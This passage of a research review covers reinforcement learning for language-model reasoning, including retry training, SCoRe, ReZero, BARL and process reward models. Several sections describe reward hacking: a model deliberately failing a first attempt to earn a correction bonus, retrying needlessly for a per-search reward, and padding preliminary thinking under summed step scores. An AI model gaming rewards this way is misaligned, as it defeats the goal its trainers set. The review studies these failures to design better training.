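| 5 | 4 | 0 of 16 |

After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems on levels 4 and 5 within 16 samples. The pretrained model solved none in 16,384 samples per level (the zeros in the table), so its average success rate there was below about one in 5,500, with 95% confidence. Solutions may have been possible, but a group of four rollouts would almost never have contained one. Reinforcement learning must therefore have improved performance on these levels indirectly, by rewarding shortcuts that worked on easier problems.

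The order of events fits this account. Early successes used mostly single contractions. Macro contractions began to rise after about 5,000 training steps and overtook single ones at about 12,500, while parallel contractions spread later. By the end, most macros in the model's solutions were ones it had found earlier.

### Imitating successes, mistakes included

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which samples rollouts in the same way, keeps the successful ones and trains the model to imitate them. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off. GRPO kept improving, and its lead was largest on the hardest problems.

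Models trained with either method tried many shortcuts, but under imitation far more of them were invalid, meaning that no combination of the rules allowed them. A rollout can contain an invalid step and still end on the right letter, and imitation trains the model to reproduce the whole rollout, including that step. GRPO also uses the failed rollouts. Suppose two of four rollouts succeed, and the same invalid step appears in one success and both failures. Imitation makes that step more likely, whereas under GRPO the three rollouts containing it have advantages of +1, −1 and −1, which add up to −1.

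The study's appendix shows that, with unlimited samples and very small updates, imitating successes changes the model in the same direction as the policy gradient. The benefit of using failures must therefore come from how training works in practice, with small groups and many successive updates.

GRPO also gives rare successes more weight, while imitation weights every success equally, which may account for part of GRPO's lead on hard problems. Setlur's comparison isolates the role of failures better because its version without failures kept GRPO's weights for the successes. Including the failures still made a difference.

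### What pretraining has to supply

The researchers had made the pretraining data themselves, so they could change how often it included contractions. The program that generated the chains chose at random among the possible rewrites, and a setting called ρ multiplied the weight of contractions. With three expansions and one contraction available, the contraction has a probability of 1/4 at ρ = 1 and 4/7 at ρ = 4. Models pretrained at low ρ never reliably developed shortcuts during reinforcement learning. At higher ρ, shortcuts appeared earlier and more often.

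A higher ρ makes contractions more common and more often consecutive. To separate these effects, the team made a training set with as many contractions as at ρ = 2 but fewer in a row. The model trained on it behaved much like the one at ρ = 1. The difference therefore came from seeing several contractions in a row, which seems natural because a macro merges consecutive steps.

The team then tried a pretrained language model, Qwen3-4B, on simplifying logic circuits. One example is A ⊕ (B ⊕ B), where ⊕ gives true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. B ⊕ B is always false, so the expression reduces to A. They replaced the names of the operations with meaningless tokens so the model could not rely on what it had read about them. They fine-tuned the model to remove one operation at a time, then trained it with GRPO and a limit of 128 tokens.

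The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solution fitted the limit, but rarely solved those with longer solutions, even with 1,024 samples. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits on the four harder levels within 16 samples. All of these solutions used at least one valid macro, and none contained an invalid step.

The macros carried over to some new cases. The training problems had required two of them, and the model applied these on all 42 test circuits where they fitted. It applied a third, which training had never required, on 7 of 9. All three remove a part of the circuit that always has the same value. On 11 circuits that called for a different kind of simplification, (X and Y) or X → X, the model never found the shortcut.

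The study shows that a final reward can select procedures that were not in the training examples. Such procedures could give a model more approaches to switch to, but the study doesn't show the model switching strategy after a failure. A macro only shortens a path that already works, and a tight token limit discourages retrying after a failed path because retries lengthen the rollout. The evidence that training strengthens switching itself comes from Countdown.

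### Does training create strategies or reweight them?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that current reinforcement learning mostly reweights what the base model can already do. They measure pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, trained models scored higher at k = 1, but their base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a base model could also solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could.

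With so many attempts, a base model might guess the right number. To check for this, the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest school arithmetic problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems.

Average accuracy can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 11% to 40%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves the second only about 23% of the time.

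The second rate can fall even if the model never solves that problem in training. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared a training run with the same number of samples from the base model. The run solved problems faster at first but fewer in the end. It also produced fewer different answers to problems it had not yet solved. Those problems gave it no reward signal, so the loss of variety must have spread from the ones it had solved. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a similar account, in which updates on other problems narrow the policy before training has reinforced a rare correct solution often enough.

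This view is compatible with the claim that training strengthens retrying. In the worked example, the model already switches after 10% of its failures, and training reweights its behaviour by raising that share. But reweighting limits what a retry can achieve. If training also narrows the range of approaches, a model may learn to switch more often but have fewer approaches to try. Pass@k does not measure switching directly, because it counts separate rollouts and relies on an outside check to find the right one. A model that retries within a rollout has to recognise the failure itself.

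Setlur and colleagues reply that training merely sharpens the base model when the problems don't require long searches or the token limit prevents them. Their method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025 from 35.5% to 43.8% with one attempt per problem, and from 65.2% to 67.2% with 32. The second gain is weak evidence for their view because it amounts to less than one of the 30 problems.

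Countdown provides stronger evidence. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) removed every puzzle with a solution of the form A/B + C, or a four-number extension of it, from the training data. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to use these forms anyway. The base model could already write them, but it very rarely did so on the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many samples as in training. So training mainly taught the model when to use them. This matters for switching strategy because a model has to choose a second approach that fits the problem.

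The rewrite study goes further, because its pretraining data contained no shortcuts and the pretrained model solved nothing on the top two levels. It shows that training on final results can build complete solutions that the starting model almost never produces. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that training can combine existing skills into longer solutions that were absent before.

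But the zeros depend partly on the token limit. A level 5 problem needs only four more contractions than the limit allows, so with a higher limit the pretrained model might have solved some of these problems using familiar steps. Training gave the model a shorter route to answers it may already have been able to reach. The circuit test has the same limitation.

The study also does not show how often this happens in ordinary mathematics, where Yue's team found little sign of it. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites a count on AIME 2024 and MATH500 in which just 0–1% of problems could be solved only by the trained model, with up to 1,024 attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), from the same month, still describes the question as debated.

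One theoretical result suggests that some narrowing is unavoidable. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats training as moving probability among strategies that many problems share. It proves that when different strategies suit different problems, any update that raises average accuracy must lower the success rate on some problem. Switching strategy within a rollout might reduce this trade-off. If a model can recognise that one approach has failed and has enough tokens left to try another, it is in effect following a single strategy that works on problems suited to either approach.

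## Training with several attempts: why second tries are learned or abandoned

In most of the experiments so far, the model decided whether to try again. Other researchers have built a second attempt into the task, so retries happen often enough to reinforce. But a model can waste the second attempt by repeating the first.

### SCoRe and the collapse into repetition

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) introduced SCoRe, an early method for training a model on two attempts. The model solved a problem, then received the same instruction to correct any error and rewrite the solution, whether its first answer was right or wrong. Before training, the second attempt lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 52.6% to 41.4%, because the model corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems but replaced right answers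 with wrong ones on 15.8%.

The researchers first tried imitation, fine-tuning the model on its wrong answers paired with right ones. This turned the loss of 11.2 points into a gain of 1.8. During this training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts but worse at correcting its own, which had changed in the meantime. When the researchers added pairs in which both answers were right, the model's second attempts no longer corrected wrong answers or spoiled right ones.

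Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model practises on its current mistakes, so Kumar and colleagues used a standard form of it to reward the second answer. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon rarely changed its answer. They argue that two policies can score equally well on the training problems. One improves on its first attempt, while the other gives its best answer immediately and then repeats it. Only the habit of improving carries over to new problems, but the reward does not favour it.

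Training seems to teach the model to repeat its first answers because revising them initially lowered its score. A model that copied its first answers would have scored 52.6% on the second attempt, while revising them scored 41.4%, so the quickest way to raise the reward was to stop revising. Once revision is rare, the reward does little to make it more common.

### Two stages and a bonus

SCoRe's first stage rewards only the second answer and uses a strong KL penalty to keep first answers close to the original model's. The model therefore goes on making its usual mistakes, and it can raise its reward only by making the second answer better than a copy. The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement:

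reward for the second attempt = r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one (they are not recovery rates), and α is 10. The reward is 11 for fixing a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for staying wrong and −10 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

If the first attempt also received credit for the second, failing and then recovering would earn a total reward of 11, while being right twice would earn 2. This could teach a model to fail its first attempt on purpose. SCoRe prevents that by crediting each attempt only with its own reward, so a wrong first answer earns 0 whatever follows.

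Separate credit also changes what the bonus does. Because r₁ is fixed before the second attempt begins, subtracting 10r₁ acts as a baseline and cancels on average, leaving 11r₂. On average, the bonus therefore gives the second answer eleven times its usual weight relative to the first answer and the KL penalty, and does not otherwise favour corrections.

After both stages, the model scored 60.0% on first answers and 64.4% on second ones, a gain of 4.4 points. Before the two stages, its second answers had scored 11.2 points lower than its first, so the change between attempts improved by 15.6 points. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. The share of wrong first answers that the model fixed still rose, from about 10% to 14.5%.

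The evidence of learned correction is better in programming. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short coding problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro trained with SCoRe solved 52.4% on its first attempt and 64.6% on its second. It corrected a wrong answer on 15.2% of the problems, up from 7.9% before training, and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 3.0%, down from 4.9%.

The first stage and the bonus both seem to help. On MATH, the gain from the first attempt to the second fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus, though each drop amounts to only about ten problems. A model trained on single attempts had slightly better first answers, at 61.8%, but its accuracy fell to 59.4% when it was asked to revise.

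A second attempt also uses computation that could instead produce a fresh answer. With 32 solutions per problem, taking the most common of 32 separate answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 answers, correcting each once and taking the most common raised it by 10.5 points.

### Telling the model that it was wrong

Telling the model that its first answer was wrong removes the incentive to copy it, because a copy is certain to fail. Chung, Du and Fu (2025) used this simpler arrangement in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with PPO on 8,000 mathematics questions. For each question, they drew a number of attempts at random, from one to five, and stated it in the prompt. After a wrong answer, they told the model it was wrong and asked it to try again. A right answer earned a reward of +1, whichever attempt it came on.

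Across five sets of mathematics problems, a second attempt raised the average accuracy of the model trained with several attempts from 45.6% to 52.5%. A model trained on single attempts improved from 42.3% to 43.2%. The second attempt thus corrected about 13% of the first model's failures and less than 2% of the other's. Two more attempts raised the first model's accuracy only slightly, to 53.8%.

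The study also reports slightly better first answers, but this result is less certain. The multi-attempt model got two more problems right on AIME 2024 and four more on AMC 2023, both small competition sets, but scored lower on the much larger MATH500 and OlympiadBench.

Wrong answers in the correct format received a reward of −0.5, but the paper does not make clear whether this applied to every failed attempt or only to a final failure. Penalizing every failure would make passing on the first attempt more valuable. It could not teach the model to give up, because the task supplied the retry and the model had no option to stop. Training could only affect how well the model used the retry.

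In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on single attempts, then gave it five attempts at each problem, with only a message such as "try again" after each wrong answer. On about 70% of the problems it never solved, the model gave the same answer all five times. Models released by other developers also repeated themselves more after reinforcement learning. The share of answers that were new fell from 78.0% to 65.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, and from 38.0% to 15.4% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO.

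Single-attempt training probably contributes in two ways. Its rollouts never include a message rejecting an answer, so the model gets no practice responding to one. The training also concentrates probability on fewer answers, as the Countdown experiments showed, which makes the model likely to repeat the same answer.

Including the "try again" messages in training raised success within five attempts from 79.7% to 88.5% on problems like those in training. The largest change on other tasks was on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Single-attempt training had lowered five-attempt success there from 75.2% to 66.8%, and training with the messages raised it to 85.2%. But MMLU questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected answer would score 100% within five attempts, and the result mostly measures whether the model avoids repetition. The benefit also did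 not always transfer, since adding retries to training on questions about facts in Wikipedia slightly lowered success on theorem problems, from 31.8% to 29.2%.

The study also tested changes to the reward. Halving the value of a success with each further attempt reduced the number of attempts by about 10% without reducing overall success. A penalty for repeated answers was

λ · (1 − E/T)

where E is the number of different answers among T attempts and λ sets the size of the penalty. The share of new answers rose from about 80% to 90% during training. A new answer does not have to come from a new approach, however, because a different slip in the same calculation also counts. These results show that training can stop a model from repeating itself, but not that it teaches strategy switching.

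### Paying for the reflection or for the retry

In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025), a model that failed a task wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong and then tried again. If the second attempt passed, GRPO rewarded only the tokens of the reflection and set the advantage of all other tokens to zero, so neither answer received credit. The aim was to teach a general skill of diagnosing mistakes. Each group contained several reflections on the same failure, so the baseline was the average success after that failure, which is the relevant comparison in the worked example.

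The team trained models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on Countdown and on function calling, where a model chooses a software tool and fills in its inputs. Average accuracy after two tries rose by 16.0 points on Countdown and 9.0 on function calling. Better first tries account for about 12.3 and 7.8 of those points, although training never rewarded a first try.

Bensal and colleagues suggest that learning to reflect improved the models' reasoning in general. However, some reflections may have worked out the solution, in which case rewarding them would also have trained the model to solve the task. The trained reflections were shorter and more general, which counts against this explanation without ruling it out. The models also recovered from more of their first failures after training. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B's recovery rate rose from about 9% to 15%.

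In *ReZero*, Dao and Le (2025) trained a model to answer questions by searching a collection of documents, and gave it an extra reward for each retry, meaning each search after the first. The worked example shows the risk that such a reward strengthens repeating more than switching. In that example, stopping is worth 0, repeating 0.1 and switching 0.4. If every retry earns an extra 0.2, repeating is worth 0.3 and switching 0.6, and V rises from 0.07 to 0.15. The push towards repeating grows fivefold, from +0.0063 to +0.0315, while the push towards switching grows by only about a third, from +0.0231 to the same +0.0315.

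A retry that never works would still earn a reward of 0.2, more than stopping would. This reward can also encourage retries after a success. If the first search has already found the answer, another search still raises the expected reward as long as its chance of spoiling the result is below 0.2.

ReZero rewards retries only if the rollout ends with a complete answer in the required format. This stops the model from earning the reward by searching without ever answering. The model can still be rewarded for needless searches, because the reward requires neither a correct answer nor a failed first search. Dao and Le suggest that the reward could shrink with each retry. They also describe a reward for varied queries, with a penalty for near-duplicates, but their experiment did not include it.

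Dao and Le used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and documents about the Apollo 3 mission, and corrupted some search results during training so that retrying would be useful more often. Accuracy peaked at 46.88% with the reward for retrying and 25.00% without it. These peaks represent 15 and 8 correct answers on a test set of 32 questions, which is too small to rule out chance. Both models later fell to 0%, the one with the retry reward by step 450 and the other by step 700. Dao and Le left open whether the extra queries were real reformulations.

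The table compares what each method gives credit for.

| Method | What follows an attempt | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| SCoRe, second stage (Kumar and colleagues) | A request to correct any error, whether or not there is one | Each attempt for its own result, plus a bonus if the second improves on the first and a penalty if it is worse |
| Multi-attempt training (Chung and colleagues) | If the answer is wrong, a message saying so | A right answer on any attempt, with no discount for lateness |
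| "Try again" training with the reward changes (Liu and colleagues) | If the answer is wrong, a request to try again | A right answer, worth less the later it comes, minus a penalty for repeated answers |
| Reflect, Retry, Reward (Bensal and colleagues) | If the attempt fails, a request to reflect and then a second try | The reflection only, if the second try passes |
| ReZero (Dao and Le) | Search results, with no verdict on them | Each search after the first, if a complete answer follows, plus separate rewards for a right answer, the right format and finding the right passage |

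### Can a model earn full reward without reflecting?

*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generalizes the argument about SCoRe's collapse. Each training problem has a fixed answer. Once the model has found it by trial and error, a policy that writes it down directly earns full reward. A policy that makes a mistake and corrects it can earn no more, and earns less if later rewards are discounted or tokens are limited. The paper concludes that a policy without reflection can always be optimal on the training problems. It also notes that a reflective policy can do equally well if longer responses are not penalized, and offers this as a partial explanation for the "aha moment".

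The theorem establishes which policies are optimal but doesn't predict which one training will find. A model can memorise answers only if it sees the same problems often enough in training, whereas a habit of recovering from mistakes can raise its reward on problems it has never seen. As the worked example showed, a model learns little about retrying from final rewards once its first attempts nearly always pass. So the objection is strongest late in training on a fixed set of problems, when updates made for other reasons can weaken the model's tendency to switch strategies.

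To show that memorising can work, the researchers trained a model with GRPO for several passes over the same problems and limited its answers to 32 tokens. It learned to give the final answer without any reasoning, and its training accuracy matched that of a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but it did poorly on new problems. Because the limit left almost no room for reflection, the test does not show that a model with more room would memorise.

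A second theorem shows how much adapting can help on new problems. It can be illustrated with a tree that branches in two at every step and has the right answer at one of its end points. With three levels of branching, there are eight end points. A policy that ignores what it has learned finds the answer with probability 1/8, while one that crosses off each failed end point and returns to the start always finds it. With d levels, the probabilities are 1/2ᵈ and 1, so the ratio between them grows exponentially with d.

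But in the proof, the first policy gets only one trip through the tree, while the other gets as many as it needs. With eight trips, a policy that chose end points at random, with no memory of earlier trips, would find the answer about 66% of the time. Most of the gap in this example therefore comes from extra tries rather than from learning which ones have failed. The adaptive policy can also see whether each answer is right, which a model solving a new mathematics problem usually cannot do.

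The researchers' remedy, BARL, treats the answer as uncertain during training. It is based on Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, in which a policy earns its expected reward over several hypotheses about the task and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. For each problem, BARL samples five solutions and treats their final answers, along with the true one, as candidates. It then values a reasoning step as

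Σᵢ Qᵢ · wᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to bᵢ · exp(−β · Dᵢ)

Here Qᵢ is the value of the step if candidate i were right, and bᵢ is the model's probability for that candidate given the text so far. Dᵢ is the total mismatch between the rewards expected for earlier steps under candidate i and the rewards observed, and β sets how strongly a mismatch counts. The reward for a step is a kind of progress bonus, equal to the rise in the model's probability of the answer.

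Suppose the model gives equal probability to the answers 12 and 15, and 15 is right. An earlier step had raised the probability of 12 by 0.6 and left the probability of 15 unchanged. If 12 were right, that step should have received a reward of 0.6, but it received 0. With β = 1, the weight on 12 is multiplied by exp(−0.6), about 0.55, so its share falls from 50% to 35%. Steps towards 15 now count for more, which gives the model an incentive to switch.

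In a toy test, a small network had to write a given digit three times in a row. Training used the digits 0 and 1, and the test used 2. The network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning memorised 000 and 111 and failed the test, while the one trained with BARL succeeded. However, the comparison favours BARL because its list of candidates included 222, and it rewarded the network for trying that sequence during training, which ordinary reinforcement learning never did.

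The gains in mathematics were modest. Across four sets of problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 63.5% with GRPO, 64.5% with an added progress reward and 65.1% with BARL. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, BARL used up to 50% fewer tokens than GRPO. The untrained model reflected more often than the BARL model but was less accurate, and how often models reflected was only weakly linked to their accuracy. BARL seems to have made the models' reasoning more efficient, but these results are not direct evidence that it preserved strategy switching.

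### Training on failures and restarts

*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had a model diagnose its failed or inefficient attempts, identify the turn where the trouble began and restart from there with its own advice in the prompt. The training text joined the original beginning to the new continuation but left out the advice, so the model had to learn to act well without it. In these joined attempts, only the text after the restart affected the update. The method also gave successful attempts extra weight and used supervised fine-tuning to maintain the model's ability to diagnose and retry.

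With a 7-billion-parameter model, the restarted attempt received a higher reward than the original 73.9% of the time on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulation, but only 19.6% of the time on longer science tasks. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the method scored 0.928 on ALFWorld, compared with 0.720 when trained with GRPO. It still scored 0.894 without restarts, so most of the gain came from the method's other changes. Restarts mattered more on school arithmetic, where removing them lowered the score from 0.721 to 0.562. GRPO scored 0.474 on the same task.

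Like the resets described earlier, these rollouts mainly train a model to avoid errors. The extra fine-tuning does train the model to diagnose failures, but its retries also start before the error and include advice.

Shi and colleagues also reproduced Reflect, Retry, Reward. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it did slightly better than GRPO on ALFWorld but worse on MATH500, where it scored 53.2% and GRPO scored 57.2%. The benefit of rewarding only reflections may therefore depend on the task, though this comparison comes from the developers of a competing method.

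*Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents CIPO, a method that puts one of the model's own failed attempts back into the prompt with the original question and samples eight new answers. GRPO compares these answers with one another, so the model earns credit for recovering from that failure better than it usually does. CIPO also includes some successful attempts, with an extra penalty for turning a right answer into a wrong one, and raises their share if the model starts making that mistake. It trains on ordinary attempts at the same time.

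On six sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B averaged 59.8% after training with GRPO and 64.4% after training with CIPO. Giving GRPO twice as many samples per question raised its average only to 61.1%, so the extra sampling does not explain the whole gain. On three competition sets, the model trained with CIPO solved an average of 85.6% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 78.3% for the model trained with GRPO. This suggests that practising corrections did not narrow the range of problems the model could solve.

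Ren and colleagues tested correction directly by giving the models existing solutions to revise. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 67.6% before training to 70.7% with GRPO, which used ordinary final rewards, and 75.4% with CIPO, which included practice on failed attempts. The skill carried over to symbolic and algorithmic problems, but accuracy on commonsense questions stayed at about 49% with either method.

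## Step-by-step rewards in mathematics: what changes after a mistake

A final reward does not penalize a failed attempt in itself. It depends only on whether the model eventually reaches the right answer. Process supervision can change this, because it may score the mistake, the steps of the retry, or both. Researchers use the term for several kinds of reward, which affect retrying quite differently.

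### Four kinds of step reward

The model in the worked example stops after 60% of its failures, repeats its approach after 30% and switches to another after 10%. Repeating works 10% of the time, and switching works 40% of the time.

Suppose every failed attempt costs c. The model has already paid for the first failure, so that cost doesn't affect what it should do next. A single retry earns 1 with probability r and loses c otherwise, so it is worth

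r − c(1 − r)

This is positive only if r is greater than c/(1 + c), which is 1/6 at c = 0.2. Repeating is then worth 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08, and switching is worth 0.4 − 0.12 = +0.28. With these numbers the penalty looks useful, because training discourages repetition from the start instead of strengthening it first.

The penalty can discourage switching earlier in training, while the model is still bad at it. If switching worked only 10% of the time, like retrying the same approach, both would have an expected reward of −0.08, and training would make stopping more likely. The model would then switch less often and have fewer chances to get better at it. Penalties for single steps also add up, so a failed attempt with five wrong steps loses 1.0 at the same rate. A retry would then have to succeed more than half the time to be better than stopping, and switching with a 40% success rate would have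 an expected reward of −0.2.

A bonus for each valid step has the opposite effect. If each valid step earns 0.02, a retry with ten of them gains 0.2 even when r is zero, just as each retry gains 0.2 in the ReZero example. The bonus can also change which retry is better. If repeating a familiar method produces 20 valid steps and trying an unfamiliar one produces 5, both options are worth 0.5 with the bonus included.

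A third kind of reward pays for the change in a fixed estimate of eventual success. Let Φ(s) be the estimate for the text s. A step that extends s to s′ earns

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, these rewards add up over a rollout to the last estimate minus the first. If Φ is 0 at every ending, the total is −Φ(start), which is the same for every rollout of the prompt. Likewise, the rewards from any later point onward add up to −Φ at that point. If Φ is 0.07 after the first failure, the value of every option from there drops by 0.07, to −0.07 for stopping, 0.03 for repeating and 0.33 for switching. The gaps between the options and the slopes stay the same.

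Errors in the estimate also cancel. Suppose Φ is only 0.05 after the decision to switch, when the true chance is 0.4. The decision loses 0.02, but the second attempt loses only 0.05 at the end instead of 0.4, so the total is again −0.07.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved the general result, called potential-based reward shaping, in 1999. It has several conditions:

- The estimate depends only on the current state, which here is the text so far, and stays fixed.
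- The rewards use the same γ as the training objective.
- The estimate has the same value at every ending, including an early stop.
- Falls count as much as rises. If only rises earned a reward, a model could profit by making mistakes and mending them.

Shaping can also reduce noise. In the worked example, the average squared credit at the decision after a failure falls from 0.143 with the overall success rate as the baseline to 0.065 with an accurate Φ. This works only if each step gets credit for the rewards that follow it. Basic GRPO instead gives every token the total for its rollout, and shaping adds the same constant to every total, so it changes nothing.

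The fourth kind uses labels that end at the first error and so contain no information about recovery. The result depends on how the scorer rates the steps after the error. If it rates them all as wrong, and the policy trains on that score alone, a successful retry earns no more reward than stopping.

The table gives the slopes at the start of the worked example under each kind of reward.

| Reward | Stop | Repeat | Switch |
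|---|---|---|---|
| Final result only | −0.0294 | +0.0063 | +0.0231 |
| Final result, minus 0.2 for each failed attempt | −0.0017 | −0.0176 | +0.0193 |
| Final result, plus 0.02 for each of ten valid steps in a retry | −0.0630 | +0.0315 | +0.0315 |
| Final result, plus the change in a fixed estimate | −0.0294 | +0.0063 | +0.0231 |
| A score that an error fixes for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### The first comparisons ranked finished solutions

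Interest in process supervision began with a different problem, which was that models could reach right answers through wrong reasoning. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared process supervision with outcome supervision on school arithmetic. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) summarizes their results: both methods led to similar final performance, but models trained with process supervision reached correct answers through incorrect reasoning less often.

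Lightman's team at OpenAI moved to the harder MATH problems and collected far more human feedback. People marked the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers trained a process reward model (PRM) on these labels and an outcome reward model on final answers only. They then used each model to choose the best of many finished solutions to a problem.

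The PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the MATH test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8%, and picking the most common answer 61.3%. The two reward models were trained on different data, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison in which only the kind of supervision differed. Process supervision gave better results at every amount of data tested.

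The same experiment showed how much right answers reached through wrong reasoning can distort a reward model's training. In one version, the large PRM labeled each whole solution as sound or unsound, replacing the check of the final answer. The small outcome model trained on these labels chose noticeably better solutions than one trained on final-answer checks. This is good evidence that step labels help identify sound solutions.

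Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the solution-writing model by reinforcement learning, so their results are not evidence about retrying. They also supervised the process reward model (PRM) only up to the first wrong step. This limited the labelling work and kept the comparison simple, since outcome and process supervision then both show that a solution contains a mistake, and process supervision also shows where. But the PRM never learned from human labels what a good correction looks like.

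### Solutions that contain a corrected error

Stopping at the first error made sense when models rarely noticed their mistakes, but it works less well for models that abandon an attempt and start again. Lightman's team scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one of them is a mistake and gets 0.05 instead, the score drops to 0.04, even if the next step corrects it.

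In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether PRMs misjudge such solutions. They made two test sets of solutions that all ended with the right answer, one in which every step was correct and one in which the model had made an error and corrected it. The table shows how often three published PRMs judged the solutions correctly.

| PRM | No errors | A corrected error |
|---|---|---|
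| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

A policy trained on the last two would often lose reward for recovering from a mistake. However, the test measured judgement of existing solutions and did not train a policy.

*Beyond the First Error* addresses this problem with two labelling rules. A step counts as wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and as right if it corrects the error or starts a new approach without errors. Yang and colleagues had a reasoning model apply these rules and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on 1.7 million samples. When this PRM chose among 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem, 81.6% of its choices were right, compared with 77.8% for the next best PRM. On AIME 2024 it only tied with MathShepherd.

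Another common way to label steps without human judgement is to run several continuations from each step and count the step as correct if any of them reaches the right answer. But a model that corrects itself can reach the right answer from a wrong step, so this test can label wrong steps as correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) therefore has a language model relabel a step as wrong if later reasoning fixed a flaw in it.

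Relabelling the mistake is right if the aim is to find false statements. But the original label was more accurate for estimating the chance of eventual success, because a mistake that the model reliably repairs barely lowers that chance. In training, relabelling the mistake does not in itself discourage retrying, as long as the correction gets a good label of its own.

Some newer work still uses labels that don't allow for recovery from an error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels all the text up to a given step instead of the step alone, and text that contains an error stays labeled as erroneous even if a later step corrects it. This makes sense for checking whether a derivation is free of mistakes. Used as a reward during a long search, it would mark a successful second attempt as erroneous because the first one failed.

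Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, build recovery into the scorer. For each step it predicts a break probability α, that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a repair probability β, that it resolves or replaces an earlier error. If g is the chance that the reasoning was valid before the step, the chance afterwards is

g(1 − α) + (1 − g)β

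Suppose the reasoning starts valid and a step has α = 0.9, so g falls to 0.1. If the next step has α = 0.05 and β = 0.8, g rises to 0.095 + 0.72 = 0.815. With β fixed at zero, g would stay below 0.1.

Most of the step labels come from the OpenAI data, which end at the first error and so contain no direct examples of repair. To address this, Gan and colleagues also use labels for final results. When a solution seems to go wrong but ends correctly, training can raise β for a later step or lower α for the step that looked wrong. The correct answer alone isn't enough to tell which adjustment is right. The method improved on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by an average of 5.6% when the scores guided a search, and by 2.1% in reinforcement learning. These gains could come from better scoring of first attempts as well as of repairs.

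### Summed scores and worst scores

When a policy trains on step scores, how those scores are combined can matter as much as their accuracy. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied the standard method, which credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones.

One training example has three steps of preliminary thinking followed by six solution steps, several of them wrong. The thinking steps received +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82. Every solution step received a negative value, even the valid ones, because errors came after them. The model could therefore raise its reward by thinking without solving the problem. Training with summed scores collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Adding a final reward on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

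The alternative, PURE, uses the lowest step score in a rollout. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that score as its return, and every later step gets 0, so adding valid steps no longer accumulates reward. In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation of the minimum that gives most of the weight to low scores.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the minimum step score alone raised its average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on final answers alone. On MATH-500, the runs with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of the run without them. Combining the minimum with final rewards on a tenth of the problems gave the highest average, 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from AMC23, a small competition set, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60.0%. On the other four sets, the three averages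 are within one point of each other.

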